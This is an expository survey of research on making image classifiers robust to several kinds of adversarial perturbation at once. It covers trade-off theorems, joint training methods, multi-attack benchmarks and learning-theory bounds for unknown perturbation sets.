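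Theorem 2 states that the average error against ℓ∞ changes of size 2η and these swaps is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), so the bound approaches 1/2 as the number of positions grows. The attacks again make examples with opposite labels look alike. For a positive example, x₀ is usually near 1, an ordinary value for a weak feature. Some weak features will happen to be near −1, and the attacker can swap one of them with x₀. The result closely resembles what the ℓ∞ attacker can make from a negative example. The match is imperfect, so the bound is slightly below 1/2. For α = 2, N = 49 and at least 200 weak features, Tramèr and Boneh estimate that every classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%. Yet for each attack on its own, there is a different classifier that errs less than 10% of the time.

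This is a crude model of rotation. Rotating a photograph of a cat moves all the pixels together and keeps the cat's shape, but the model has no shape to preserve. It has only one informative number, which the attacker can hide.

Other proofs reach similar conclusions from different starting points. *Can we have it all?* proves that, in a simple statistical setting, there is a trade-off between resisting adversarial pixel changes and resisting random rotations and shifts. Singla et al. (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, consider two images, a black dot and a white dot on grey backgrounds. The problem is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If shifting the image must never change the classifier's answer, every pixel needs the same weight, so the classifier can use only total brightness. Suppose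 the image has 1,024 pixels and the dot is one unit lighter or darker than the grey. An attacker can then cancel the dot's effect by changing every pixel about a thousandth of a unit. A classifier that looked only at the dot's usual position would resist this attack, but would fail if the dot moved.

Measurements on trained networks are less clear-cut. Engstrom and colleagues compared ordinary models with models trained against ℓ∞ changes. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, the ℓ∞ training lowered accuracy under rotation and shift attacks from 26% to 1.2%. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy slightly, from 2.8% to 6%. They describe the two kinds of robustness as largely "orthogonal", meaning that training for one does little for the other, which is a weaker finding than a conflict between them.

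### The original experiments

Tramèr and Boneh also looked for conflicts in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They first trained models against one kind of attack each, then trained joint models against several kinds, using either all the attacks on each image or only the most damaging one. To test the joint models, they let the attacker choose the most damaging kind of attack for each of 1,000 images.

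If resisting one attack did not conflict with resisting another, a joint model could match each specialist against the attack that specialist was trained on. Its accuracy when the attacker chooses the attack for each image could then be as high as the weakest specialist's score, if the different attacks fooled it on the same images. The table compares that upper limit with the accuracy of the best joint model in each experiment.

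| Images | Attacks | Ceiling | Best joint model | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, rotation and shift | 91.4% | 83.8% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, ℓ1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 5.1 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, rotation and shift | 71.0% | 65.7% | 5.3 points |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, ℓ1, ℓ2 | 71.8% | 52.4% | 19.4 points |

Joint training thus usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error, but it was still clearly worthwhile. On CIFAR-10, the model trained only against ℓ∞ changes had just 16.4% accuracy when the attacker could also use ℓ1 changes, compared with 61.1% for the joint model.

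Part of each shortfall may come from images that a model classifies correctly under one attack but not the other, which can happen even without any conflict. Comparing the models on one attack at a time avoids this problem. On CIFAR-10, the joint model scored 65.7% against ℓ∞ changes, about 5 points below the specialist's 71.0%, and 62.5% against ℓ1 changes, about 4 points below the specialist's 66.2%.

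The MNIST model that fell to 52.4% also suffered from gradient masking, which means that attacks relying on its gradients could fail even though it wasn't robust. The gradient measures how the error responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Most MNIST pixels are completely black, with value 0, and the ℓ∞ attack could change a pixel by at most 0.3. The network learned to ignore values below about 0.3, which works well against ℓ∞ changes. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels past that threshold, but a tiny change to a black pixel has almost no effect, so the attacker can't use the gradient to find which pixels to push.

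The ℓ∞ specialist had also learned to make gradient-based attacks fail without becoming robust to ℓ2 changes. It kept 78% accuracy against a gradient-based ℓ2 attack, but only 14% against an ℓ2 attack that used only the model's answers. Tramèr and Boneh's joint training also relied on gradient-based attacks, so the joint model could reduce its training error without becoming robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes. We therefore can't treat its 19-point shortfall as the size of an unavoidable conflict.

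### Attacks that combine two kinds of change

An attacker who can rotate a picture or add noise to it can also do both. Tramèr and Boneh studied attackers who split a budget between the two, for example by using half the permitted noise and half the permitted rotation.

Against a linear classifier, dividing the budget between two ℓp norms gains the attacker nothing. The effect on the classifier's score is a weighted average of the two separate effects, so it can't exceed the larger one. Rotations and shifts behave differently. A small rotation may do as much harm as a large one, which leaves the attacker spare budget for noise. Tramèr and Boneh proved that the mixture is then strictly stronger, at least for linear classifiers that give x₀ the most weight. Their trained networks behaved in much the same way:

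| Images | Attacks | One kind per image | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |

With a non-linear classifier, combining two kinds of ℓp change can do more damage than using either alone. Suppose α = 2 and x₀ is right 97.7% of the time, and the attacker may use an ℓ∞ change of 1.5η or an ℓ1 change of 3. Tramèr and Boneh construct a classifier that takes only the sign of x₀, multiplies it by 3, and adds the weighted weak features. An ℓ1 attacker can reverse that sign but gains nothing by pushing x₀ further. With 10,000 weak features, the classifier keeps about 67% accuracy against an attacker who must choose one kind of change.

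An attacker who mixes the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks can use a third of the ℓ1 budget to set x₀ to 0, and two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to move the average of every weak feature to 0. Nothing in the altered example then depends on the label, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy. A defence can therefore resist each of two attacks, and an attacker who picks between them, even when no defence can resist their mixture.

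Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* that dividing a budget restricts the attacker too much. Adding faint noise to a rotated photograph doesn't change how it looks to a person, so the researchers allow the attacker to use the full rotation and the full noise together. For a distribution like Tramèr and Boneh's, they prove that no linear classifier can then exceed 50% accuracy, given at least 24 features and a limit on how far x₀ can move. They note that deeper networks might do better.

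They also trained several CIFAR-10 models and tested them in both ways:

| Attacks used in training | ℓ∞ or rotation and shift | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| Whichever of the two does more harm | 49.9% | 14.3% |
| Both together | 38.6% | 19.4% |
| A random choice of ℓ∞, rotation and shift, or both together | 49.2% | 35.3% |

Training a model only against attackers who use one kind of change at a time gave it little protection against both kinds together. More surprisingly, the model trained only on combined attacks resisted them less than the model trained on a random choice among the two single kinds and the combination. A different training schedule raised the scores from 19% to 35%, so the photographs did not set the limit on the earlier scores.

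When an attack combines more than two kinds of change, the order of the changes also matters. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) combined ℓ∞ noise with rotation and with changes to hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. An ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model kept 10.8% accuracy when the order was random and 3.7% when the attacker searched for a harmful order. A model trained on such combinations kept 32.3% and 21.8% respectively. *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) provides a public leaderboard for attacks of this type.

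### Whether natural images contain such conflicts

Theorem 1 proves that conflicts can exist by describing data in which one does, but it doesn't prove that they exist in photographs. Tramèr and Boneh say that distributions like theirs are "much simpler than real-world data" and need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesize that current models learn superficial statistics that resemble the toy data. If so, the conflict comes from what the models have learned, and a model that relied on other features of the same photographs might avoid it.

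The theorem may not carry over to the experiments, partly because the attacks in them do not remove the information a person uses. A photograph of a ship still plainly shows a ship after every pixel is changed by 4/255 or the image is turned by 20 degrees. People seem able to cope with both, although nobody can run a white-box attack on a person to check. The joint CIFAR-10 model's two accuracies, 65.7% and 62.5%, also total 128%, well above the maximum of 100% in the toy case.

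A smaller conflict could still account for the 4 or 5 points that joint training loses, but some of that loss is avoidable. Tramèr and Boneh point out that the rotation attack on CIFAR-10 leaves black areas at the picture's edges. A simple rule could send pictures with black areas to the rotation specialist and all others to the ℓ∞ specialist. Its average over the two attacks would match the specialists' average of about 77%. Tramèr and Boneh's best joint model did not learn this rule and averaged 73%. However, the rule would fail against combined attacks, because an attacker could rotate a picture slightly to send it to the rotation specialist, then add ℓ∞ noise, against which that specialist scored 0%.

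The best recent evidence for a conflict in real photographs concerns colour. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) analyse how a model's error responds to very small changes. They assume that the error's gradient has an inner product of at least C with some direction u that carries information about the label. For ℓ2 changes, the shortest such gradient has length C divided by the length of u. If the model must also ignore colour changes, its gradient has to be at right angles to every colour direction, and the shortest one then has length C divided by the distance from u to the space spanned by those directions.

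Suppose there are only two coordinates, the first of which is colour, with u = (3, 4) and C = 20. The shortest gradient has length 20/5 = 4 without the colour requirement and 20/4 = 5 with it. Ignoring colour therefore raises the model's minimum sensitivity to small ℓ2 noise by 25%. The increase is zero if u is at right angles to the colour directions, and very large if u lies almost entirely along them. Xie and colleagues plausibly assume that real images fall somewhere in between, but their theorem doesn't determine the size of the increase.

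Their experiments on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, found large differences between training methods:

| Training method | ℓ∞ attack | Colour attack |
|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% |
| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% |

All three methods train against several attacks. Xie and colleagues' TaFD predicts the type of attack from the image and uses different parts of the network for different types. It dominates MNG on these two attacks, so MNG's resistance to colour changes does not fully explain its low ℓ∞ score. Neither TaFD nor RAMP dominates the other. The gap between them is consistent with the conflict the theorem predicts, but it could also come from the training methods. The theorem can't rule out a classifier that scores 25.5% against the ℓ∞ attack and 37.4% against the colour attack.

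## How far protection against one kind of attack carries over to others

Even when two kinds of robustness do not conflict, a defence built for one may be useless against the other. Araujo and colleagues made a geometric argument that this happens with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, in a section of their 2020 paper headed "No Free Lunch for Adversarial Defenses". If an image consists of d numbers, the changes within an ℓ∞ limit fill a d-dimensional cube around it, and the changes within an ℓ2 limit fill a d-dimensional ball. They proved that when the cube and the ball have equal volumes, the fraction of that volume they share tends to zero as d grows.

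### Why the cube and the ball hardly overlap

In two dimensions the overlap is large, because a square and a circle of equal area share about 91% of it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. For an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, the ball of equal volume has a radius of about 0.8, and these are close to the limits that researchers commonly use. We can see what happens by picking a point in the cube at random:

1. Each of the 3,072 changes is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.03 and 0.03, so its square averages 0.03²/3 = 0.0003.
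2. The squared length of the whole change therefore averages about 0.92. It hardly varies, because the sum has so many terms, and its standard deviation is only 0.015.
3. To be inside the ball, the point needs a squared length of at most 0.65. That is 18 standard deviations below the average.

Nearly all of the cube thus lies outside the ball. Araujo and colleagues put the overlap for CIFAR-10 at no more than 10^−578 of the volume. This figure is too small. The formula in their proof gives a bound of only about 10^−13, and a sharper calculation puts the overlap near 10^−81. The error doesn't affect the argument, because all of these numbers are effectively zero.

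They conclude that a defence with complete protection against ℓ∞ attacks "is not guaranteed to offer any protection against ℓ2 attacks". This is nearly right, but the cube contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.03, so the defence does guarantee protection against ℓ2 changes up to that size, which is far below 0.8.

### What happened when they tested it

The lack of a guarantee does not mean a lack of protection. Araujo and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 models and attacked them, with limits of 0.031 for ℓ∞ and 0.83 for ℓ2:

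| Attacks used in training | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ | 85% | 43% | 37% |
| ℓ2 | 85% | 37% | 52% |
| The more damaging of the two | 80% | 37% | 50% |
| A random choice of the two | 80% | 40% | 55% |

The ℓ∞-trained model kept 37% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks, compared with 52% for the ℓ2-trained model and 0% for the undefended model. Even more protection carried over in the other direction, with the ℓ2-trained model scoring within 6 points of the ℓ∞-trained model against ℓ∞ attacks. If protection depended on overlap, each model's accuracy against the other kind of attack should have been close to zero.

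The attacks did change with the training as the geometry suggests. The ℓ2 attack changed its most altered pixel value by an average of 0.075 against the undefended model and 0.200 against the ℓ∞-trained model, so it was concentrating its budget on fewer pixels against the trained model. Araujo and colleagues took this and a similar experiment as evidence that ℓ∞ training leaves ℓ2 robustness "almost null". But an attack can change its shape and still succeed less often, as happened in their own accuracy results.

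### Why volume is the wrong measure

An attacker looks for the most harmful change, and how harmful a change is depends on the classifier. Volume would matter if attackers picked changes at random, and Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem describes that case.

Suppose a linear classifier adds up 3,072 pixel values, each with a weight of 1. An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.03 can move the total by 0.03 × 3,072, or about 92. An ℓ2 attacker with a limit of 0.8 can move it by 0.8 × √3,072, or about 44. If the classifier withstands the ℓ∞ attack on some image, it also withstands the ℓ2 attack by a wide margin.

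Now suppose that one weight is 1 and the rest are zero. The ℓ∞ attacker can move the total by 0.03 and the ℓ2 attacker by 0.8, about 27 times as much, so resistance to the first attack is very weak evidence of resistance to the second. Protection carried over completely in the previous case and hardly carries over in this one, even though the cube, the ball and their overlap are the same in both.

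### Protection against the norms in between

*Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses a different geometric argument to prove that a classifier which resists both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes must also resist some changes in every norm between them, including ℓ2. For a linear classifier, the ℓ2 case can be proved in four steps. Let m be the amount by which the weighted sum of the inputs must change before the classifier's answer changes, S the sum of the weights' absolute values, and M the largest of those values.

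1. The classifier resists ℓ∞ changes up to ε∞, so ε∞S is less than m.
2. It resists ℓ1 changes up to ε₁, so ε₁M is less than m.
3. Each squared weight is at most M times the weight's absolute value, so the sum of the squared weights is at most SM.
4. An ℓ2 change of size √(ε₁ε∞) moves the total by at most √(ε₁ε∞) × √(SM), which equals √(ε₁M × ε∞S) and is therefore less than m.

With the limits that Croce and Hein used for CIFAR-10, ε₁ = 2 and ε∞ = 2/255, the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is about 0.125 and does not shrink as images get larger. For a classifier of any shape, the guaranteed radius is √(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1)), which is only 0.037 here and falls as the input dimension d grows.

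Most image networks lie between these two cases. They are made of linear pieces, so the stronger guarantee applies to an image as long as the permitted changes stay within one piece. Croce and Hein designed a training method, MMR-Universal, that pushes the edges of the linear pieces and the boundaries between classes away from the training images in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distance, but doesn't train for ℓ2. Verification software proved that the resulting CIFAR-10 network was correct on 35.4% of test images for every permitted ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ change, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.1.

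This happened even though none of the ℓ1 attacks that Croce and Hein ran on an ordinary network fell within the ℓ∞ limit, and none of the ℓ∞ attacks fell within the ℓ1 limit. The lack of overlap therefore did not prevent a provable defence against both, or one that also covered a third norm. However, the defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images to only 53%. A network that they trained on all three kinds of attack scored 65% on unaltered images and 43% under attack, but the verification software could not certify it on any image.

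Their results also suggest that training on more kinds of attack doesn't always help. A network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks kept 47.5% accuracy when the attacker could use any of the three norms, compared with 43% for the jointly trained network. However, the perturbation limits in this experiment were small, and attacks give only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

### Training against several attacks at once

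The simplest joint methods train either on every attacked version of an image, to minimise the average error, or only on the most damaging one, to minimise the worst-case error. The second option saves little computation, because finding the most damaging attack requires running them all. If each attack takes ten steps, training against three norms takes about three times as much work as training against one. In Araujo and colleagues' experiments, adding a second norm raised the training time on four processors from one day to two.

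Later methods try to reduce this cost or to manage the conflicts between attacks:

- **MSD** (multi steepest descent), by Maini, Wong and Kolter, builds a single attack for each image. At every step it tries the best move under each norm and keeps whichever raises the error most. It needs one gradient per step instead of one for each norm, though it still has to evaluate several candidate moves.
- **E-AT**, by Croce and Hein, starts from a network that is already robust to one norm and trains it a little further, using either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ attack on each batch of images. It leaves out ℓ2 because of the geometric result above. With common limits of 12 for ℓ1 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, √(ε₁ε∞) is about 0.61, which is more than the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Each batch costs about as much as in single-norm training.
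- **RAMP**, by Jiang and Singh, identifies the two norms that trade off most sharply and penalises the network for giving different outputs on the two altered versions of an image. It also mixes in updates from ordinary training to recover accuracy on unaltered images. It has to generate both attacks every time.

These methods were designed for two or three norms. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) considered 21 attacks, including fog, blur, JPEG compression and whirlpool-shaped distortions. Generating all of them at every training step would take a great deal of computation. Picking one at random takes much less, but the same attack may come up several times in a row and undo what the network had learned about the others.

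Wang and colleagues took an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network and trained it further on one kind of attack at a time. Training on ℓp attacks made the network more robust to most of the visual distortions, but training on most of the distortions made it less robust to ℓp attacks. The total change in accuracy across all pairs of attacks was negative. Training on a distortion that makes parts of the picture blocky even lowered accuracy against that same distortion.

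So protection carries over much better in one direction than in the other. The volume of an overlap could not have predicted this, because it is the same from either side. Wang and colleagues treat the choice of which attack to train on as a multi-armed bandit problem. Their method keeps a running estimate of how much training on each attack has recently helped against that attack and the others. It picks the promising attacks more often but still tries the rest occasionally. They report better overall robustness than with random sampling, using little computation.

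### Attacks left out of training

A developer can train only against attacks that somebody has already thought of. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced a benchmark called ImageNet-UA to measure how well models withstand unforeseen attacks. They trained 48 models, each against one of eight attacks, on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The main score covers six attacks that developers are asked not to train on. One is the ℓ1 attack, and the others warp the picture, alter its JPEG-compressed form, or add fog, snow or striped noise. In each case, the attacker chooses the details that do the most harm.

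Some of these attacks are much harder to resist than others, so the benchmark scores a model's accuracy against each attack as a percentage of the best accuracy that adversarial training against that attack achieved. A score of 100 means the model does as well as the best model trained specifically to resist that attack.

| Attacks used in training | Score against ℓ∞ | Average score, six held-out attacks |
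|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, up to 4/255 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, up to 16/255 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, up to 32/255 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, best setting | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2, best setting | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training on small ℓ∞ changes tripled the score on the held-out attacks. Stronger ℓ∞ training improved the ℓ∞ score but lowered the held-out score, so a developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have thought the defence was still getting better. Among the single-norm models in the table, the ℓ2-trained model did best on attacks not used in its training. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to its training doubled the computation and gained 0.2 points.

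In a 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark around eight attacks on the full ImageNet collection and reported plain accuracy instead of a ratio. The table shows four of the models they tested and four of the attacks. DINOv2 is a large vision model trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, without adversarial training.

| Model | JPEG | Warping | Coloured shapes | Snow | Average of all eight |
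|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2-trained | 39.7% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞-trained | 52.6% | 26.3% | 8.1% | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 | 14.3% | 42.6% | 46.2% | 14.2% | 27.7% |

The ℓ∞-trained ViT-base does better than the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 against all eight attacks and against ℓ∞ changes, and it is 21 points more accurate on unaltered images. ViT-base also has a newer design, so these differences can't be attributed to the training attack alone. Among the ResNet-50 models, ℓ2 training had a better average than ℓ∞ training, 13.9% versus 10.0%.

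DINOv2 has a higher average than ViT-base and is far better against coloured shapes, but ViT-base is far better against JPEG attacks. Five of the ten models that Kaufmann and colleagues list rank first against at least one of the eight attacks.

Some changes to training improved accuracy against unforeseen attacks without an obvious sacrifice. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues combined ℓ∞ training with PixMix, which blends training pictures with abstract patterns. Average accuracy against unforeseen attacks rose from 37.3% to 45.1%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3% to 91.4%. The model trained with ℓ∞ training alone had therefore not reached a limit on how well a network could do at both.

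### Average and worst-case scores on MultiRobustBench

A defence can score well on average and still fail almost completely against particular attacks. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The types included the three ℓp norms, colour changes, two ways of warping the image and two attacks on its JPEG form.

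MultiRobustBench describes each test by its knowledge set, the attacks that the developer could use when building the defence. A developer has full knowledge if this set includes every attack in the test, partial knowledge if it includes some, and no knowledge if it includes none. Most earlier work on joint training assumed full knowledge. All 16 models on the benchmark had partial knowledge or none, and the model that performed best on average had trained on attacks covering less than 9% of the test.

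The benchmark's main measure is the competitiveness ratio, which is 100 times the model's accuracy under an attack divided by the accuracy of a small network trained on the same attack. If the small network is 60% accurate and the model is 30% accurate, the ratio is 50. One leaderboard ranks models by their average ratio over the 180 attacks, and the other by their lowest. In 2023 the top scores were 67.8 for the average and 3.3 for the lowest.

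A lowest ratio of 3.3 means that the model's accuracy against some attack was at most 3.3%. A classifier that labelled every picture "cat" would be right 10% of the time, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and its lowest ratio would be at least 10, three times the leader's. The benchmark's rules exclude such a classifier by requiring usable gradients, and it would be worthless as a defence. The lowest ratio over so many attacks may be too harsh a measure to tell useful models apart.

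The model that ranked first on the average leaderboard was trained with MNG, which learns to generate useful noise for training against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. A different model led the worst-case leaderboard, and it was trained on image changes limited by an estimate of how different two pictures look to a person. The top three models in the worst case ranked fourth, fifth and sixth on average, and they had the lowest accuracy of all 16 models on unaltered images.

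Dai and colleagues also found that longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case. One of the warping attacks caused the entire drop, and the lowest ratio for every other type of attack improved. Extra training images raised the average but left the worst case about the same. A developer who tracks only the average could therefore make steady progress for a long time without noticing that one kind of attack still defeats the model almost every time.

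### Whether rankings hold from one threat model to another

RobustBench keeps separate rankings for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, each at one fixed strength. When Croce and colleagues described it in 2021, the leading CIFAR-10 model on the ℓ∞ list had 66.56% robust accuracy. Two years later, the method used to train that model also appeared on MultiRobustBench, where a version trained on ℓ2 attacks came second on average and a version trained on ℓ∞ attacks came seventh. But the ℓ∞ version was the best of all 16 models against one of the warping attacks, which makes it the better choice when that attack is the main concern.

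The ranking of defences can change even when the norm stays the same. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy falls as the permitted change grows, instead of testing at one size. A model that ranks first at 8/255 may lose accuracy faster than the others and fall behind them at 12/255. When they varied the size of the ℓ2 changes, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. For ℓ∞ changes on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places.

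Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by their distance from a "defense frontier", the highest accuracy that any tested model achieves at each size of change. A model with the highest accuracy at every size would have a distance of zero. The method produces a single ranking for each norm by giving every size in the range some weight, so a defender who expects mostly small or mostly large changes could reasonably rank the defences differently.

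Joint training against the three norms has continued to improve. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights to Jiang and Singh's method. At two settings, it reports the best accuracy so far for a CIFAR-10 network that must resist ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on the same image. The first setting has an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the second has an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, and both have an ℓ1 limit of 12. The geometric result for linear classifiers would extend ℓ1 and ℓ∞ protection to ℓ2 changes of only about 0.31 at the first setting and 0.61 at the second, so the network has to get the rest of its ℓ2 robustness from training.

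The evidence on larger models is mixed. On ImageNet-UA, ConvNeXt-V2 networks improved steadily with size, from 9.8% with 29 million parameters to 19.1% with 198 million. But Dai and colleagues found that, among adversarially trained ResNets, the two smaller networks generally had higher competitiveness ratios than the two larger ones. They suggest that larger networks fit the attacks used in training too closely. This could explain both results, because the ConvNeXt-V2 networks had no adversarial training and so no particular attack to fit. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews attempts to make one model robust at many attack strengths. It reports that new training objectives have so far brought only marginal improvements over standard adversarial training, and that larger models and combinations of several models take too much computation to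 be practical.

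## Defending without knowing the attack in advance

A developer who builds a defence before knowing what attackers can do may be unable to tell a robust classifier from a fragile one. Suppose the inputs are numbers and the training data contain only two, 0 labelled "positive" and 10 labelled "negative", in equal shares. In world A, the attacker can move 0 to any number up to 6 but can't change 10. In world B, the attacker can move 10 to any number down to 4 but can't change 0. The table gives the robust accuracy of two classifiers in each world.

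| Classifier | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive up to 7, negative above | 100% | 50% |
| Positive up to 3, negative above | 50% | 100% |

Each world has a perfectly robust classifier, but the number 5 must be positive in world A and negative in world B, so no classifier is perfectly robust in both. The attacker acts only after training, so the training data are identical in the two worlds, and more copies of 0 and 10 would not help. Choosing the label of 5 at random would not solve the problem either. If a classifier calls 5 positive with probability a, its error is at least (1 − a)/2 in world A and a/2 in world B. These add up to 1/2, so its error is at least 25% in at least one of the worlds.

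No-free-lunch reasoning has more force here than in Wolpert and Macready's theorems because it needs only two worlds that the developer can't rule out, rather than an average over every conceivable problem. It also differs from Tramèr and Boneh's proof, in which the attacker could destroy the information that any classifier needs. Here a robust classifier exists, but the developer doesn't know which one it is. A correct label for 5 would be enough to identify it, provided that attacks don't change the true label. Without that label, a developer who has good reason to think world A is much more likely can still make a sensible bet. Measurements of robustness to unforeseen attacks can provide such reasons, but not a guarantee.

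Locus Lab (2020), a machine-learning research group, pointed out that attacks increasingly resemble real-world transformations, while researchers have struggled to extend defences beyond convenient sets of perturbations, such as those within an ℓp limit. The group says this is because the methods for training and testing robust models need a well-defined perturbation set.

### When the developer knows the perturbation set

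Telling the developer which world is real removes the problem in the example, and two papers from 2026 prove that it nearly removes the problem in general. Both papers concern a class of classifiers, such as all networks of a given design. Learning theorists measure the richness of a class by its VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its members can label in every possible combination. Classifiers with a single cutoff, like those in the table, have d = 1 because they can give any one number either label but can't label 3 negative and 7 positive.

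*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proves two bounds for every class with finite d and every known perturbation set. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy.

- If some classifier in the class has zero robust error, O((d + log(1/δ))/ε) training examples are enough to get robust error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Without that assumption, O((d + log(1/δ))/ε²) examples are enough to come within ε of the best robust error in the class, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

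Apart from the constant factor hidden by the O, both bounds equal those for ordinary learning with no attacker. Montasser (2026) proved the first bound independently and slightly earlier in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, along with a version of the second that has extra logarithmic factors. The best previous bound could grow exponentially with d.

Both methods train many robust classifiers on random selections of the data and let them vote. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, each selection keeps each example with probability 1/2. To see why voting works, suppose that one example is left out and the vote then gets an altered version of it, z, wrong. At least half of the classifiers trained without the example are wrong about z. Every classifier trained with it is right, because robust training covers all the permitted changes. So any classifier that is wrong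 about z was trained without the example. A class with small d can't produce enough different patterns of mistakes for this to happen with many examples at once. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that it can happen with at most 60d examples, however many there are. With d = 1 and 6,000 examples, that is at most 1%.

This approach reduces the number of examples needed, but not the computation. Montasser proves that for some classes a learner must call its robust training routine at least d* times, where d* is the dual VC dimension. For a class with VC dimension d, d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 calls when d = 10. With fewer calls, the learner's robust error can exceed 20% at least a third of the time, even with unlimited examples. The proofs also assume that the routine finds the classifier with the lowest possible robust error on its training data, which adversarial training only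 approximates.

Hanneke and Shaeiri write that robustness does not increase the number of examples needed, "uniformly over all perturbation maps". The same number is enough whichever perturbation set the developer faces, but the developer must still know the set, and the result does not mean that one classifier resists every set. The second bound also guarantees only a classifier that performs nearly as well as the best one in the class. On Tramèr and Boneh's data, with both attacks allowed, even the best classifier has a robust error of at least 50%.

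### Learning from attacks

A developer who cannot write down the perturbation set may still have access to a person or program that carries out attacks. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, analyse how much such access helps. Their bounds use the Littlestone dimension, L, which is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time, the learner sees the correct label after each prediction, and some classifier in the class is always right.

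For 1,024 possible cutoffs on a line, L is 10, because a learner that sides with the majority of the remaining cutoffs eliminates at least half of them with each mistake. If the cutoff can be any real number, L is infinite, although d is still 1.

| What the developer has | Guarantee | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect attack oracle | Robust error of at most ε | O((L + log(1/δ))/ε) examples and about L queries for each |
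| An imperfect attack | Error of at most ε against that same attack | O(L log(L/δ)/ε) examples, and the same bound on queries |
| Only real attacks after release | At most L successful attacks in total | An update after each success |

All three guarantees assume that some classifier in the class resists the attacks perfectly, and the first two hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

A perfect attack oracle takes a classifier and a labelled example, and either returns a permitted change that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists. The developer can tell the two worlds apart with one query, by submitting the classifier with its cutoff at 7 and the example 10. In world B the oracle returns a number between 4 and 7, and in world A it confirms that the classifier is safe on that example. The general method goes through the training examples in turn, updates the classifier whenever the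 oracle finds an attack, and stops after a full pass without one. Every successful attack is a mistake of the kind that L counts, so the method makes at most L updates.

Montasser and colleagues also prove that some dependence on L is unavoidable, using a larger version of the two-worlds example. It has 1,025 points in a row, the first positive and the last negative, with a cutoff hidden in one of the 1,024 gaps. The attacker can move the first point anywhere before the cutoff and the last point anywhere after it. A classifier that puts the cutoff in any other gap has a robust error of at least 50%. Binary search finds the right gap in 10 queries. By their theorem, every learner needs at least 5 in the worst case, even one that knows the distribution of unaltered inputs perfectly.

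On a continuous line, ten such queries would narrow a range of 10 to about 0.01, but an attacker could still use the remaining gap. If the oracle returns uninformative attacks, no finite number of queries is enough. So a learner with a perfect oracle and no other knowledge of the perturbation set can handle a class only if L is finite, whereas finite d is enough when the learner knows the set. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, study a case in between, in which the learner knows a collection of possible perturbation sets. They give the first positive results for learning classes with infinite L using a perfect oracle.

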